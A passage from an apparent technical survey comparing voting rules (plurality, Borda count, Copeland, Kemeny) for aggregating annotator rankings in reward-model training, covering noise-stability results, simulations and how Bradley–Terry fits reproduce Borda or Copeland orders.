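Heilman (2023), in *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Correlations at most 1/10*, raised the limit to about 0.108. The proof cuts the plane into circles around the origin and compares the circle that holds the clean point with the circle that holds the corrupted one. If each region takes a third of every circle, 120-degree arcs are the most stable arrangement. But a division can also gain stability by giving one region more of the inner circles and another more of the outer ones, because corruption tends to leave a point at a similar distance from the origin. Uneven shares make the arcs less effective, and for small correlations this loss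 outweighs the gain. Heilman bounded the gain and the loss separately, with estimates too loose to cover larger correlations.

In August 2026 *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* extended the range to correlations between −1/2 and 2/5. The proof first gathers each region's pieces on every circle into a single arc. It then makes one estimate for each pair of circles and combines these estimates into an integral operator, the continuous counterpart of a matrix, which compares the gain from uneven shares with the loss. The sectors are best if no eigenvalue of this operator exceeds 2 in absolute value. Heilman checked a sufficient condition for this by computing explicit bounds for radii up to 5 and using a general bound for larger radii, where the normal distribution has almost no weight.

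Negative values of ρ describe errors that favour responses other than the original choice, which have little to do with annotation. At ρ = −1/2, every ballot changes. For negative ρ, plurality is the *least* stable low-influence rule, which is the result needed for MAX-3-CUT.

The positive half covers only extremely noisy data. A correlation of 2/5 or less means that at least 60% of ballots have been replaced at random. Even the most stable rule then changes its winner at least 51% of the time, compared with 67% if the two sets of votes were independent. Preference data is almost certainly less noisy than this. Suppose the InstructGPT contractors, who agreed 73% of the time, disagreed only because of random error. Two corrupted copies of the same two-way label agree with probability (1 + ρ²)/2, which gives ρ ≈ 0.68. If some of the disagreement came from honest differences of opinion, the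 true correlation would be higher.

*Stable Gaussian Minimal Bubbles* (2019) shows that, as the data get cleaner and ε goes to zero, no three equal regions can beat the sectors by more than an error term that shrinks faster than √(1 − ρ²). The chance of a changed winner shrinks in proportion to √(1 − ρ²), so the error term eventually becomes negligible beside it. The result doesn't give any particular ε at which plurality is best, so it doesn't settle whether plurality is best for a dataset with 5% or 10% corruption.

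The remaining evidence at realistic noise levels comes from simulation. Heilman estimated how often noise changed the winner among three candidates under six rules, with ε between 0.01 and 0.1, and no rule did better than plurality at any level. At ε = 0.1, the plurality winner changed in 20.9% of elections, compared with 22.5% for instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, and 24.3% for Copeland's rule. These results support plurality over familiar alternatives, but the conjecture also covers every unfamiliar rule.

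Proving the conjecture for correlations between 2/5 and 1 will probably take new methods. Heilman expects only small improvements from the present method and considers even a correlation of about 0.615 difficult to reach at present. Reaching it would strengthen a related hardness result in computer science.

### Four or more responses

None of these proofs cover rankings of four to nine responses, like those used for InstructGPT. They fail at the step that gathers scattered pieces together. With four responses, the circles become spheres, and each region should occupy a spherical triangle, but the standard techniques gather a region into a round cap. That works on a circle, where a cap is the same as an arc, but a cap on a sphere is not a triangle. Heilman knows of no method that gathers four regions into four triangles at once.

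*On the Propeller Conjecture*, which lists the case of four or more responses as still open in late October 2026, solves a related problem about how fast stability grows as the correlation rises from zero. If the regions can have any probabilities, three 120-degree sectors give the fastest growth, and dividing the space into more regions never helps. A balanced rule needs equally probable regions, and with that condition the problem still seems beyond current methods. So for four responses the difficulty begins at correlations just above zero, where the three-response case was first solved.

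In Heilman's simulations with four candidates, plurality changed its winner 25% of the time at ε = 0.1, and Copeland's rule 31%.

### Responses of unequal quality

The counterexample by Heilman and colleagues, which they also state for voting, matters for reward modelling because the responses to a prompt are seldom equally good. Suppose that 10,000 annotators each choose one of three responses, with probabilities of 34.3%, 33.3% and 32.3%. The first response leads the second by 100 votes on average and wins nearly nine times in ten. If the leads grow with the square root of the number of annotators, as in this example, then in the limit of many annotators another low-influence rule elects each response exactly as often as plurality does and is strictly more stable.

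Unequal support does not cause this problem with two responses, because a vote threshold is still the best rule. Heilman and colleagues do not even have a conjecture about the best rule for three.

Plurality loses little in practice when one response is a clear winner or when the responses are nearly tied. If 100 annotators split 60, 25 and 15, noise of ε = 0.1 changes about seven votes, and even if all seven moved from the leader to the runner-up, the lead would shrink only from 35 to 21. In a near tie, each response has close to a one-third chance of winning. Reassigning the winner on profiles with a total probability of p changes the stability by at most 2p, so a rule with these chances can't be much more stable than the most stable balanced rule. If the conjecture is true, plurality is then close to the best possible. A better rule could make a larger difference when one response is a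 moderate favourite, but nobody has shown how large.

### What plurality discards from a full ranking

The first-place choice in a ranking of K responses determines K − 1 of the K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. Plurality therefore uses two of the three comparisons when there are three responses, and eight of the 36 when there are nine.

Defenders of plurality can reply that using the discarded comparisons would not make the winner more stable. Heilman observes that, if the conjecture is true, plurality is still the most stable balanced low-influence rule when annotators submit full rankings and the rule can use all of them. This holds for errors that replace whole ballots. Borda count has the same limiting stability under those errors, so plurality is not the only best rule.

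The discarded comparisons matter for other reasons. In the profile of 19 annotators, plurality chose A, the Condorcet loser. Plurality is also vulnerable to near-duplicates, which language models often produce when they answer the same prompt several times. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a concise answer and 40% a detailed one. If the model writes two nearly identical concise answers, each may get 30% of the first places, and the detailed answer wins. Full rankings would reveal the problem, because most annotators would rank both concise answers above the detailed one.

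Training a reward model also requires more information than which response won. Plurality gives a score of zero to every response that no annotator ranked first, whether annotators usually ranked it second or last, so the model learns nothing about the order of those responses. Plurality is easiest to defend when annotators mark only the best response in each set, because there are then no lower rankings to discard.

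## The case for Borda count on full rankings

When annotators rank every response, Borda count uses the comparisons that plurality discards. A second place earns more points than a last place, so a response that most annotators like can win even if few of them put it first. Noise-stability theory supports Borda count when random ballots replace some of the originals, and a separate theorem supports it under Mallows noise. Borda count also matters in practice because ordinary reward-model training already ranks responses by their Borda scores when every pair of responses appears equally often in the data.

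### A condition that plurality fails

Heilman wanted a counterpart of Majority is Stablest for ranked ballots. If Plurality is Stablest is true, plurality would still be the most stable rule even when voters give full rankings. Heilman therefore looked for a condition that would force a rule to take the lower places into account, and chose the requirement that it never elect a Condorcet loser, which plurality fails.

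In the resulting conjecture, Borda is Stablest, n annotators each choose a ranking of K responses independently and uniformly at random, and noise randomly replaces whole ballots. The conjecture is that no balanced rule that avoids Condorcet losers is noticeably more stable than Borda count when every annotator's influence is small enough.

Borda count itself meets the condition because a Condorcet loser always scores below average. Fewer than half of the n annotators rank a Condorcet loser above any given rival, so it earns less than n/2 points against each of its K − 1 rivals, and less than n(K − 1)/2 in total. Each ballot awards K(K − 1)/2 points across the K responses, so the average score is n(K − 1)/2, and some other response must score higher than the Condorcet loser.

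Heilman notes that many plausible conditions would make no difference, because they almost never apply to random votes. With three responses and a large random panel, for example, each response gets about a third of the first places, so a requirement to elect any response with more than half would have no effect. Condorcet losers are common by comparison. Response A's margins over B and C have correlation 1/3, because two-thirds of ballots put A either first or last and so move both margins the same way. The chance that A loses both contests is therefore 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 30%. One of the three responses is a Condorcet loser in about 91% of profiles.

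### Why Borda count and plurality are equally stable

In the picture of three arrows, a plurality ballot contributes the arrow of its first choice. A Borda ballot contributes twice the arrow of its first choice plus the arrow of its second. The six possible rankings give six contributions of equal length, spaced 60 degrees apart. As with plurality, the winner is the response whose arrow is closest to the total.

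For a large panel, this total is approximately normal and spreads equally in all directions, as it does for plurality. The correlation between the clean and corrupted totals is also the same, ρ = 1 − ε, because each ballot either stays the same or becomes unrelated to the original. The same three 120-degree sectors therefore decide the winner under both rules, so noise changes the winner with the same probability. Heilman proves this equality for any number of responses.

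Plurality is Stablest then implies Borda is Stablest almost immediately. If no balanced rule with small influences is more stable than plurality, then no such rule that avoids Condorcet losers is either, and Borda count is a rule of this kind that is as stable as plurality. The argument requires plurality to be the most stable of all rules that can use a full ranking, including its lower places. The geometric form of the conjecture covers this because it allows any number of dimensions, and ballots with more information only add dimensions.

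The implication holds separately at each level of noise. *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* proves the geometric conjecture for three regions, in every dimension, at positive correlations ρ up to 2/5. Together, the two papers imply that Borda count is the most stable rule of its kind for three responses at those correlations. As with plurality, real preference data is almost certainly less noisy than the data this result covers.

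At other noise levels, Heilman proves a weaker result that doesn't rely on a conjecture. For K responses, the best rule that avoids Condorcet losers depends on the ballots only through at most K! + K − 1 weighted sums of them. That is eight sums for three responses and 27 for four, which still leaves many possible rules.

The argument for equal stability does not depend on the points Borda count awards. Any scoring rule, meaning a rule that gives fixed points for each place, has the same limit under this noise, including one that only penalises last places. But Borda count is the only scoring rule for three responses that satisfies the condition about Condorcet losers. To see why, we can give 1 point for a first place, s for a second and 0 for a third, so that Borda count corresponds to s = ½.

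Suppose s is greater than ½. If two annotators rank the responses A, B, C and C, B, A, every pair is tied, but B wins with 2s points against 1 for each of the others. If s is less than ½, adding two more annotators with the rankings A, C, B and B, C, A keeps every pair tied, but A wins with 2 points against 1 + 2s for each of the others. In either case, if we copy the whole panel many times and then add one ballot that ranks the winner last, the winner loses both head-to-head contests by one vote but still has the highest score.

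### Simulated elections

Before running the simulations that support plurality, Heilman expected instant-runoff voting to be the most stable rule that avoids Condorcet losers. The table below gives the full results for three responses, as the percentage of elections in which the winner changed. The first row is the limit shared by plurality and Borda count, calculated from the formula for 120-degree sectors.

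| Three responses | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for plurality and Borda | 6.7 | 9.4 | 11.5 | 14.9 | 20.9 |
| Plurality | 6.6 | 9.5 | 11.8 | 14.9 | 20.9 |
| Borda | 6.6 | 9.6 | 11.9 | 15.0 | 21.4 |
| Kemeny | 7.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 15.4 | 21.5 |
| Instant runoff | 7.8 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 16.2 | 22.5 |
| Ranked pairs | 9.6 | 12.6 | 15.1 | 18.5 | 24.3 |
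| Copeland | 11.7 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 18.8 | 24.3 |

Ranked pairs accepts pairwise majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. The results for four responses do not include it.

| Four responses | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 7.8 | 11.5 | 13.5 | 17.7 | 25.1 |
| Borda | 8.4 | 11.1 | 13.7 | 17.7 | 25.5 |
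| Kemeny | 9.1 | 12.6 | 14.5 | 19.3 | 27.3 |
| Instant runoff | 10.3 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 22.0 | 29.5 |
| Copeland | 15.9 | 18.5 | 20.5 | 24.0 | 31.2 |

Borda count stays close to plurality throughout, as the theory predicts, and changes its winner less often than any of the other rules. Heilman suggests that simple rules do well because a rule with many conditions has more boundaries at which a small error can change the result.

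The paper doesn't state how many voters or elections it simulated, how it broke ties or how large the sampling errors are, so the smallest differences in the tables may be due to chance. For example, with 10,000 elections, the standard error of an estimate near 21% would be about 0.4 percentage points, which is most of the gap between plurality and Borda count at ε = 0.1. The results for four responses suggest sampling errors of a similar size. When errors are rare, the chance of a changed winner is proportional to the size of the boundary between the winning regions. Four cones meet along six flat faces, each a wedge of 109.5 degrees, and together these are 1.82 times the size of the boundary in a two-way majority vote. The limit at ε = 0.01 is therefore just over 8% for both rules, whereas the paper reports 7.8% for plurality and 8.4% for Borda count.

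Ties are a bigger problem for the rules at the bottom of the tables. With three responses, Kemeny and ranked pairs both resolve a cycle by overruling its narrowest majority, so they choose the same winner unless there is a tie. Yet their simulated rates differ by two to three percentage points at every noise level, which must be due to the handling of ties or some other detail of the simulation. Ties affect Copeland's rule even more, because a cycle among three responses leaves each with one win. Cycles occur in about 9% of large random elections. If the simulation broke these ties at random, the Copeland winner would change in nearly 6% of elections even without errors in the votes. The tables are good evidence that Borda count matches plurality, but they may exaggerate its advantage over rules based on pairwise majorities.

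### Errors that mostly swap neighbours

Under Mallows noise, which favours small errors over large ones, the tie between Borda count and plurality disappears.

With three responses and φ = 0.1, the noise reverses each pair of neighbours 9.1% of the time and the first and third choices 1.7% of the time. A first place is worth 2 Borda points on a clean ballot and an average of 2 − 0.091 − 0.017, or 1.89, after the noise. A last place rises from 0 to an average of 0.11 for the same reason. A second place stays at 1 on average, since the response is as likely to move up as down.

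Every response's expected score therefore moves 11% of the way towards the average, and the expected order stays the same for any clean profile. Only chance can reverse the order, and this becomes less likely as the panel grows. With 100 annotators, a response leading by 20 points would lose its lead less than 1% of the time.

Plurality has no such protection, because a response with many second places tends to gain first places from the errors. Suppose 40 annotators rank A > B > C, 38 rank B > C > A, and 22 rank C > B > A. A leads with 40 first places to B's 38. After the same noise, A averages 36.6 first places and B averages 39.8. More annotators would only make this change of winner more certain.

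Borda count is also more stable on average over random profiles. In the limit of many annotators, the central limit theorem applies as before, but the correlation between clean and corrupted totals now depends on the rule. For three responses it is

- (1 − φ²)/(1 + φ + φ²) for Borda count
- (1 − φ)(2 + φ)/[2(1 + φ + φ²)] for plurality.

At φ = 0.1 these correlations are 0.89 and 0.85, so the Borda winner changes about 22% of the time and the plurality winner about 25%. No other scoring rule for three responses does better than Borda count under this noise. Apart from a constant, any set of points is a mixture of the Borda pattern (1, 0, −1) and the pattern (1, −2, 1), which contrasts first and last place with the middle. The second pattern has a correlation of (1 − φ)²/(1 + φ + φ²), or 0.73 at φ = 0.1. Including any of it makes a rule less stable, and plurality includes a good deal of it.

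An older paper, *On the Robustness of Preference Aggregation in Noisy Environments* (Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka, 2007), comes to the opposite conclusion. It also considers swaps of neighbours, but for the worst possible profile instead of an average one. It measures the probability that a rule keeps its winner after one random swap on one ballot. With m alternatives, this probability is always at least (m − 2)/(m − 1) for plurality, but can be as low as 1/m for Borda count. For four responses, these bounds are 2/3 and 1/4.

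Plurality does well on this measure because most swaps happen below first place and don't affect its count, whereas every swap changes the Borda scores. Borda count does badly on a symmetrical profile in which all the responses have equal scores, so almost any swap that helps a response other than the winner breaks the tie in that response's favour. Such a profile gives no reason to prefer the original winner, so a developer loses little if the winner changes. The result is a reason for caution about near ties, but it does not contradict the averages, which include profiles where one response has a real lead.

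### A guarantee for longer rankings

With four or more responses, Mallows noise pulls Borda scores towards the average slightly unevenly, so it can reorder responses with close scores no matter how many annotators vote. Any guarantee that the order is preserved must therefore assume a minimum gap between scores. Kahng and colleagues prove such a guarantee.

The food-donation service that motivated their work wanted to automate the frequent decision of which organisation should receive an incoming donation. The researchers collected about 100 pairwise comparisons from each stakeholder and used them to train a separate model of each person's preferences, which predicted how that person would rank hundreds of possible recipients. The models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly. The analysis assumes that each voter has their own true ranking, whereas most earlier work with the Mallows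 model assumed one true ranking shared by everyone.

Kahng and colleagues consider the noise model well suited to predictions from a system that learned from pairwise comparisons, because the system's errors are also errors about pairs. They acknowledge that the model is a doubtful fit for many other uses. The theorem is therefore more directly relevant when language models stand in for human annotators than when people misread or click on the wrong response.

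The theorem describes the noise by the accuracy β of comparisons between a voter's first choice and their choice in place κ. The distance matters because someone who is right 90% of the time about neighbouring alternatives would almost never be wrong about two that are 30 places apart. For any β above ½ and any small number q, there is a constant T, depending only on β and q, with the following property. Suppose that one alternative's average Borda score on the true rankings exceeds another's by at least 2s, where s is at least Tκ log κ. Then Borda count on the noisy rankings puts the two in the right order with probability at least

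1 − qⁿ,

where n is the number of voters. The chance of a mistake shrinks exponentially as voters join, and the required gap grows only a little faster than κ.

The proof starts with one alternative on one ballot. The probability that noise moves it up by s places or more is at most φˢ/(1 − φ), and the same holds for moving it down. For its average score to change by s, the shifts in that direction across all n ballots must add up to at least ns. The errors on different ballots are independent, so any particular way of sharing out those ns places among the voters has a probability of at most φⁿˢ/(1 − φ)ⁿ. Multiplying this by the number of ways to share them out gives a bound of

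[2e(n + ns − 1)/(n − 1) × φˢ/(1 − φ)]ⁿ.

When the gap is 2s, two alternatives can change places only if the higher one falls by at least s or the lower one rises by at least s, so the chance of a mistake is at most twice this bound. As s increases, φˢ shrinks much faster than the first factor grows, so for large enough s the quantity in brackets is below 1 and its nth power falls exponentially in n.

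The bound is too loose to help with short rankings. With 100 voters and φ = 0.5, where noise reverses neighbours a third of the time, it helps only when the average scores differ by about 13 points. In a ranking of nine responses, the longest used for InstructGPT, they can differ by at most 8. At φ = 0.1 the scores must still differ by about 2.3 points, but with three responses the maximum difference is 2. The earlier calculation is more informative for three responses because it requires no minimum difference.

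Kahng and colleagues also tested Borda count by simulation, with 100 voters and 40 alternatives. They generated true rankings from a Mallows model, added a second round of Mallows noise with the same φ, and counted how often each pair of alternatives changed order. When all the true rankings came from the same centre, no pair changed order at φ = 0.3 or below, and at φ = 0.4 even the pairs with the closest average scores changed order less than 1% of the time. At φ = 0.9 those pairs changed order close to half the time, but the rate fell quickly as the gap in average scores widened.

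In another version, each voter was equally likely to come from either of two camps with opposite central rankings. The error rate for the closest pairs reached about 40% at φ = 0.4, because opposing ballots largely cancel in the Borda scores and leave many alternatives nearly tied. The error rate again fell as the gap widened, and Kahng and colleagues conclude that the gap matters more than how the true rankings arose. They tested only Borda count, so their results do not show that it performs better than other rules.

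Kahng and colleagues expect the theorem to extend to any scoring rule that gives strictly more points for each higher place, not just Borda count. They prefer Borda count partly because it is easy to explain. The food-donation system shows the average position that each group of stakeholders gave a recipient, and the Borda score can be calculated from that average. Their paper also proves that rules that follow pairwise majorities have no comparable guarantee.

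### Why a reward model already ranks by Borda count

The Bradley–Terry fit to the profile of 19 annotators gave the Borda order, as it does for any set of full rankings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for data with "hidden context", which is anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity.

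Let p(a, c) be the share of annotators who prefer response a to response c. At the best fit, no small change to any reward lowers the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero. Since the derivative of −log σ(u) is σ(u) − 1, collecting the terms that involve r(a) gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over all the other responses c. The right-hand side is the Borda score of a divided by the number of annotators. The left-hand side is the same quantity according to the fitted model. Training therefore adjusts the rewards until the predicted Borda score of every response matches its actual one.

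It remains to show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Suppose that r(*a*) is at most r(*b*). Then the model gives *a* no better chance than *b* against any third response, and at most a 50% chance against *b*. The sum of these probabilities for *a* is therefore at most the sum for *b*, so *a* cannot have the higher Borda score. The same argument with strict inequalities shows that a higher reward means a higher Borda score, so the two orders are identical.

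In the profile of 19 annotators, the fitted rewards imply that C beats B with probability 0.52 and A with probability 0.59, which add up to 1.11. C's actual Borda score was 21 points, or 1.11 per annotator.

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, comparisons between pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give each response any score. Full rankings make unlimited data unnecessary. Each annotator supplies every pair exactly once, so the equation holds for a panel of any size. The result also requires a finite best fit, which does not exist if every annotator ranks the same response first, because the loss keeps falling as that response's reward grows. A small penalty on large rewards fixes this and preserves the result, because it adds only an increasing function of r(a) to the left-hand side.

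The InstructGPT data met the condition on pairs within each prompt, because the team used every pair from a ranking. The third assumption is less realistic, since a real reward model can't adjust one score without affecting others. Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theory in a small synthetic experiment. Some options had a fixed value, while the others were worth either a great deal or nothing, depending on a hidden variable. The learned scores closely followed each option's Borda count rather than its average value.

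How developers collect comparisons can change the order. If the data contain only one label per pair, every p(a, c) is 0 or 1. The Borda score then counts contests won, which is why Xiao and colleagues find that a fit to such data follows Copeland's rule.

Unequal sampling can also change the ranking. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that the fit then ranks each response by its average chance of beating a rival drawn from the sampling distribution. They prove this for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and note that similar conclusions hold for reward models. In one of their examples, two equally common types of user disagree about three responses. The second response beats the first 50.2% to 49.8%, but the first beats the third 57% of the time,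 compared with 52% for the second. Raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% moves the first ahead of the second. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't correct this.

### What Borda count can offer a developer

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count is the only scoring rule that can be calculated from the share of annotators who prefer each response in each pair. A developer who has only pairwise comparisons therefore could not train the model to follow any other scoring rule, even with unlimited data. For example, if one annotator ranks three responses B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if the rankings are A, B, C and C, B, A. Plurality gives A no votes in the first case and one in the second, but the pairwise data are the same in both. Copeland's rule can still be calculated, because it depends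 only on which response wins each pair.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the Borda order matches the order of average benefit. Suppose that each response has an average value to annotators, and that individual annotators depart from this average by random amounts. If these departures are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by average value. The condition fails when some responses are much more divisive than others. For example, information about a grant for low-income students matters greatly to a minority and mildly annoys everyone else. Borda count ranks the response without the information higher because more people prefer it, and the count ignores how much they care.

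Borda count takes the size of each majority into account. In another example from the same paper, option a beats both b and c by 60% to 40%, while b beats c by 90% to 10%. Although a beats both other options, b has the highest Borda score, because its large win over c makes up for its narrower loss to a. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this failure to always elect the Condorcet winner as a defect that standard reward modelling inherits. A defender of Borda count would answer that narrow majorities are the easiest for a few bad labels to reverse, so a rule that gives those majorities less weight is more robust.

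That defence is weaker when the set of responses is arbitrary. If 55 of 100 annotators prefer a detailed answer to a concise one, the detailed answer wins when these are the only two responses. But suppose we add a slightly worse copy of the concise answer, which everyone ranks just below the original. The concise answer then gets 2 points from each of 45 annotators and 1 from each of the other 55, or 145 in total, while the detailed answer gets 110. Borda count therefore rewards a response for having inferior near-duplicates, whereas plurality penalises near-duplicates. Language models produce near-duplicates, including inferior ones, so a developer who uses Borda count should remove them before collecting rankings.

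Annotators can also exploit the rule by ranking a strong rival to their first choice lower than they think it deserves. In the profile of 19 annotators, C beat B by 21 points to 20. If two of the six annotators whose true ranking was B, C, A had submitted B, A, C instead, C would have dropped to 19 points and B would have won. Paid annotators with no stake in the result have little reason to do this, but users giving feedback on a product they rely on might.

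## The case for rules that follow pairwise majorities

Suppose that 52 of 100 annotators rank three responses x, y, z and the other 48 rank them y, z, x. Response x is the first choice of a majority, so it beats both y and z by 52 to 48. But nobody ranks y last, so Borda count puts it first, with 148 points to 104 for x and 48 for z. Ordinary reward-model training gives the same order. It sets the reward of y about 0.66 above that of x, which implies that 66% of annotators prefer y to x, when only 48% do.

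Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule would both put x first. They are Condorcet consistent, meaning they always give first place to a response that beats every other one head to head.

### Why the Condorcet winner should come first

If a developer trains a language model towards y, a majority of the annotators would vote to replace y with x. A majority would also vote to replace z with x. A Condorcet winner is the only option that no majority would vote to replace, so when one exists, choosing anything else means overruling a majority.

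The size of y's lead under Borda count also depends on z, which should not win because every annotator ranks it below y. If the language model had not generated z, Borda count would have chosen x by 52 to 48. Pairwise-majority rules decide between x and y using only the votes on those two, at least when there is no cycle. They apply majority vote, the rule with the best theoretical support for two responses, to each pair.

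Following pairwise majorities helps when some responses are near-duplicates. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call stability under near-duplicates a natural first test for reward learning. If someone adds a slightly worse copy of a losing response, the Condorcet winner normally beats the copy too and stays first. In a cycle, however, adding a copy can change the result under Copeland's rule. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three tie with one win each. Adding a slightly worse copy of B gives A and B two wins each and leaves C with one.

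If the rewards put two responses in the wrong order, the final training step can greatly amplify the error. In the idealised version of that step described by Halpern and colleagues, the optimiser multiplies each response's original probability by exp(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly rewards affect the probabilities. At β = 10, a reward lead of 0.66 for y over x increases the ratio of y's probability to x's by a factor of more than 700.

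### Majority labels make the fit follow Copeland's rule

Xiao and colleagues show that a developer can keep the usual training method and change only the data. The developer replaces the labels for each pair of responses with a single label, the majority's choice, and then fits the Bradley–Terry model as before.

By the equation behind the Borda result, a response's predicted chances of beating each rival add up to the same total as the shares of comparisons it wins against them in the data. With majority labels, every share is 1 or 0, so the total is the number of rivals the response beats, which is its Copeland score. A higher total still means a higher reward, so the rewards follow Copeland's order.

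This argument has a gap when a Condorcet winner exists. In the example, x wins two contests, so its two predicted probabilities would have to add up to 2. Each is below 1 for any finite rewards, so the equation has no solution and the rewards grow as long as training continues. A small penalty on large rewards fixes this, as it did for Borda count. With a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared rewards, x gets 1.76, y gets 0 and z gets −1.76. Even without a penalty, the loss can approach zero only if the majority's choice has the higher reward in every pair.

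Xiao and colleagues assume that every pair has equal weight, that there are no ties, and that each response can take any score. Equal weight matters less here than for Borda count, because if the majorities contain no cycle, only the majority order can bring the loss close to zero, however often each pair appears. In the example by Shirali and colleagues, where unequal sampling changed the order, majority labels would keep the Condorcet winner first.

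The weights matter again when there is a cycle. If three responses form a cycle, equal weights give them the same reward, and unequal weights can favour any of them. Cycles may be common in large sets of responses. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, even with only three annotators.

Majority labels also discard the size of each majority, so votes of 52 to 48 and 100 to 0 produce the same label. If 60% of annotators prefer the first of two responses, the ordinary fit makes its reward 0.41 higher, but a fit to the majority label makes the difference as large as the penalty allows. The order of the rewards then reflects the majorities, but the gaps between them no longer measure how many people agreed.

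Many developers already accept this loss and have in effect chosen Copeland's rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce the labels on each pair to a majority vote before fitting, and treat any split among them as noise.

### One label per comparison

With only one label per pair, the ordinary fit follows Copeland's rule without relabelling. Xiao and colleagues argue that each pair usually gets one label because a second would double the cost. They offer these single labels as an explanation for why RLHF works well in practice even though Borda count can fail to choose a Condorcet winner.

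However, the guarantee is about the recorded labels, which may differ from what most annotators would have preferred. In the earlier profile of 19 annotators, B was the Condorcet winner and C the Borda winner. Suppose that a randomly chosen annotator labels each of the three pairs. The possible results are:

| Result of three single labels | Probability |
|---|---|
| C wins both its contests | 30% |
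| B wins both its contests | 28% |
| A wins both its contests | 17% |
| The labels form a cycle | 25% |

The Borda winner comes first slightly more often than the Condorcet winner because a response's expected number of wins is the sum of its vote shares against each rival, which is its average Borda score. Single labels therefore give a noisy version of the Borda count over the whole group.

If one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, as the InstructGPT contractors did, the labels can't form a cycle, and the fit for that prompt reproduces the person's ranking. A real reward model also learns from similar comparisons on other prompts. If 52% of the labels on those comparisons favour one kind of response, the model probably learns something close to that share, and its behaviour moves back towards Borda count. Xiao and colleagues describe the agreement with Copeland's rule under single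 labels as largely incidental, and recommend majority labels for developers who collect several labels per pair.

### When the model cannot express every ranking

Real reward models can't set each response's score separately. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, which is roughly what a developer gets by training only the last layer of a network. It proves that such a model, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss or any of a broad class of similar losses, can contradict a preference that every annotator shares.

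Their example has three responses with two features each: a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Each has a near-copy. a′ and b′ are slightly lower on the first feature, and we can set c′ = (−0.01, 0.005). Suppose 60% of annotators rank the six responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c and 40% rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Everyone prefers c′ to c, but the large differences between the three groups dominate the loss. The best fit has weights of about 0.27 and 0.01 on the two features, so the model ranks c above c′.

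The model could have reproduced the majority's ranking of all six responses with weights of 1 and 4. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) points out that the original proof contains an incorrect set of weights that can be corrected, and these weights correct it for this example. The fitted order is wrong about the two lowest responses, so this example does not show a Condorcet winner losing first place, but the profile with x, y and z does, even for a model that can set every score freely.

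Ge and colleagues also prove that majority labels solve part of the problem. If the majorities form a ranking that the model can express, fitting the model to majority labels recovers it. If the model can't express that ranking, it has to contradict at least one majority, and the labels don't record whether that majority was 51% or 100%. Ge and colleagues show that every rule that uses only the direction of each majority will therefore sometimes overrule a unanimous preference.

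The solution keeps a separate record of the pairs of responses that every annotator ranks the same way. It then fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the response with the most head-to-head wins among those the model can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The method assumes that the model can express each annotator's ranking.

A more flexible model or better data may not be enough to make a reward model follow majorities. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) applies the same analysis to principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity, treating each principle as a voter. It shows that, under idealised conditions, evenly spread comparisons can make a linear model respect unanimous preferences. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, the paper also finds that the fitted model can still contradict majorities under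 those conditions. They also report its finding that replacing the linear model with polynomials of limited degree doesn't fix the failure to respect either unanimous or majority preferences.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often this happens on real rankings from small elections, in which five people ranked four statements written by a language model. They combined 500 elections and fitted a linear reward to 768 features of each statement. Bradley–Terry training reversed 22.7% of the pairs on which a majority but not everyone agreed, and 2.2% of the unanimous pairs.

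Their own method first breaks any cycles by dropping some majorities, but never unanimous ones. It then looks for weights that give the majority's choice the higher score in each remaining pair, and penalizes any shortfall. It reversed the majority's preference in 1.7% of the split pairs and 0.4% of the unanimous ones, so the features can express nearly all the majorities. Both methods used these features, so the training objective is probably responsible for most of the difference between them. However, the percentages cover only the comparisons used for fitting, so they don't show which method would predict majorities better on new responses.

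### Recovering one true ranking

The statistical case for pairwise majorities goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. It applies when all annotators are trying to report one correct ranking and their errors follow Mallows noise.

Under Mallows noise, the probability of the whole profile given a proposed ranking is proportional to φ^D, where D is the total number of pairwise judgements across all ballots that contradict that ranking. Since φ is below 1, the ballots are most probable under the ranking with the smallest D, so Kemeny's ranking is the maximum-likelihood estimate. In the profile of 19 annotators, Kemeny's ranking contradicts one fewer judgement than the next best, so at φ = 0.5 the ballots are only twice as probable under Kemeny's ranking as under the next best.

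Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, prove that Kemeny's rule with random tie-breaking needs no more votes than any other rule to recover the whole true ranking with a given reliability. They also prove that, for every pairwise-majority rule, the number of votes needed grows only logarithmically with the number of responses.

The argument for the logarithm is short. A ballot is more likely than not to put any two responses in the right order. The probability of the right order exceeds that of the wrong one by at least

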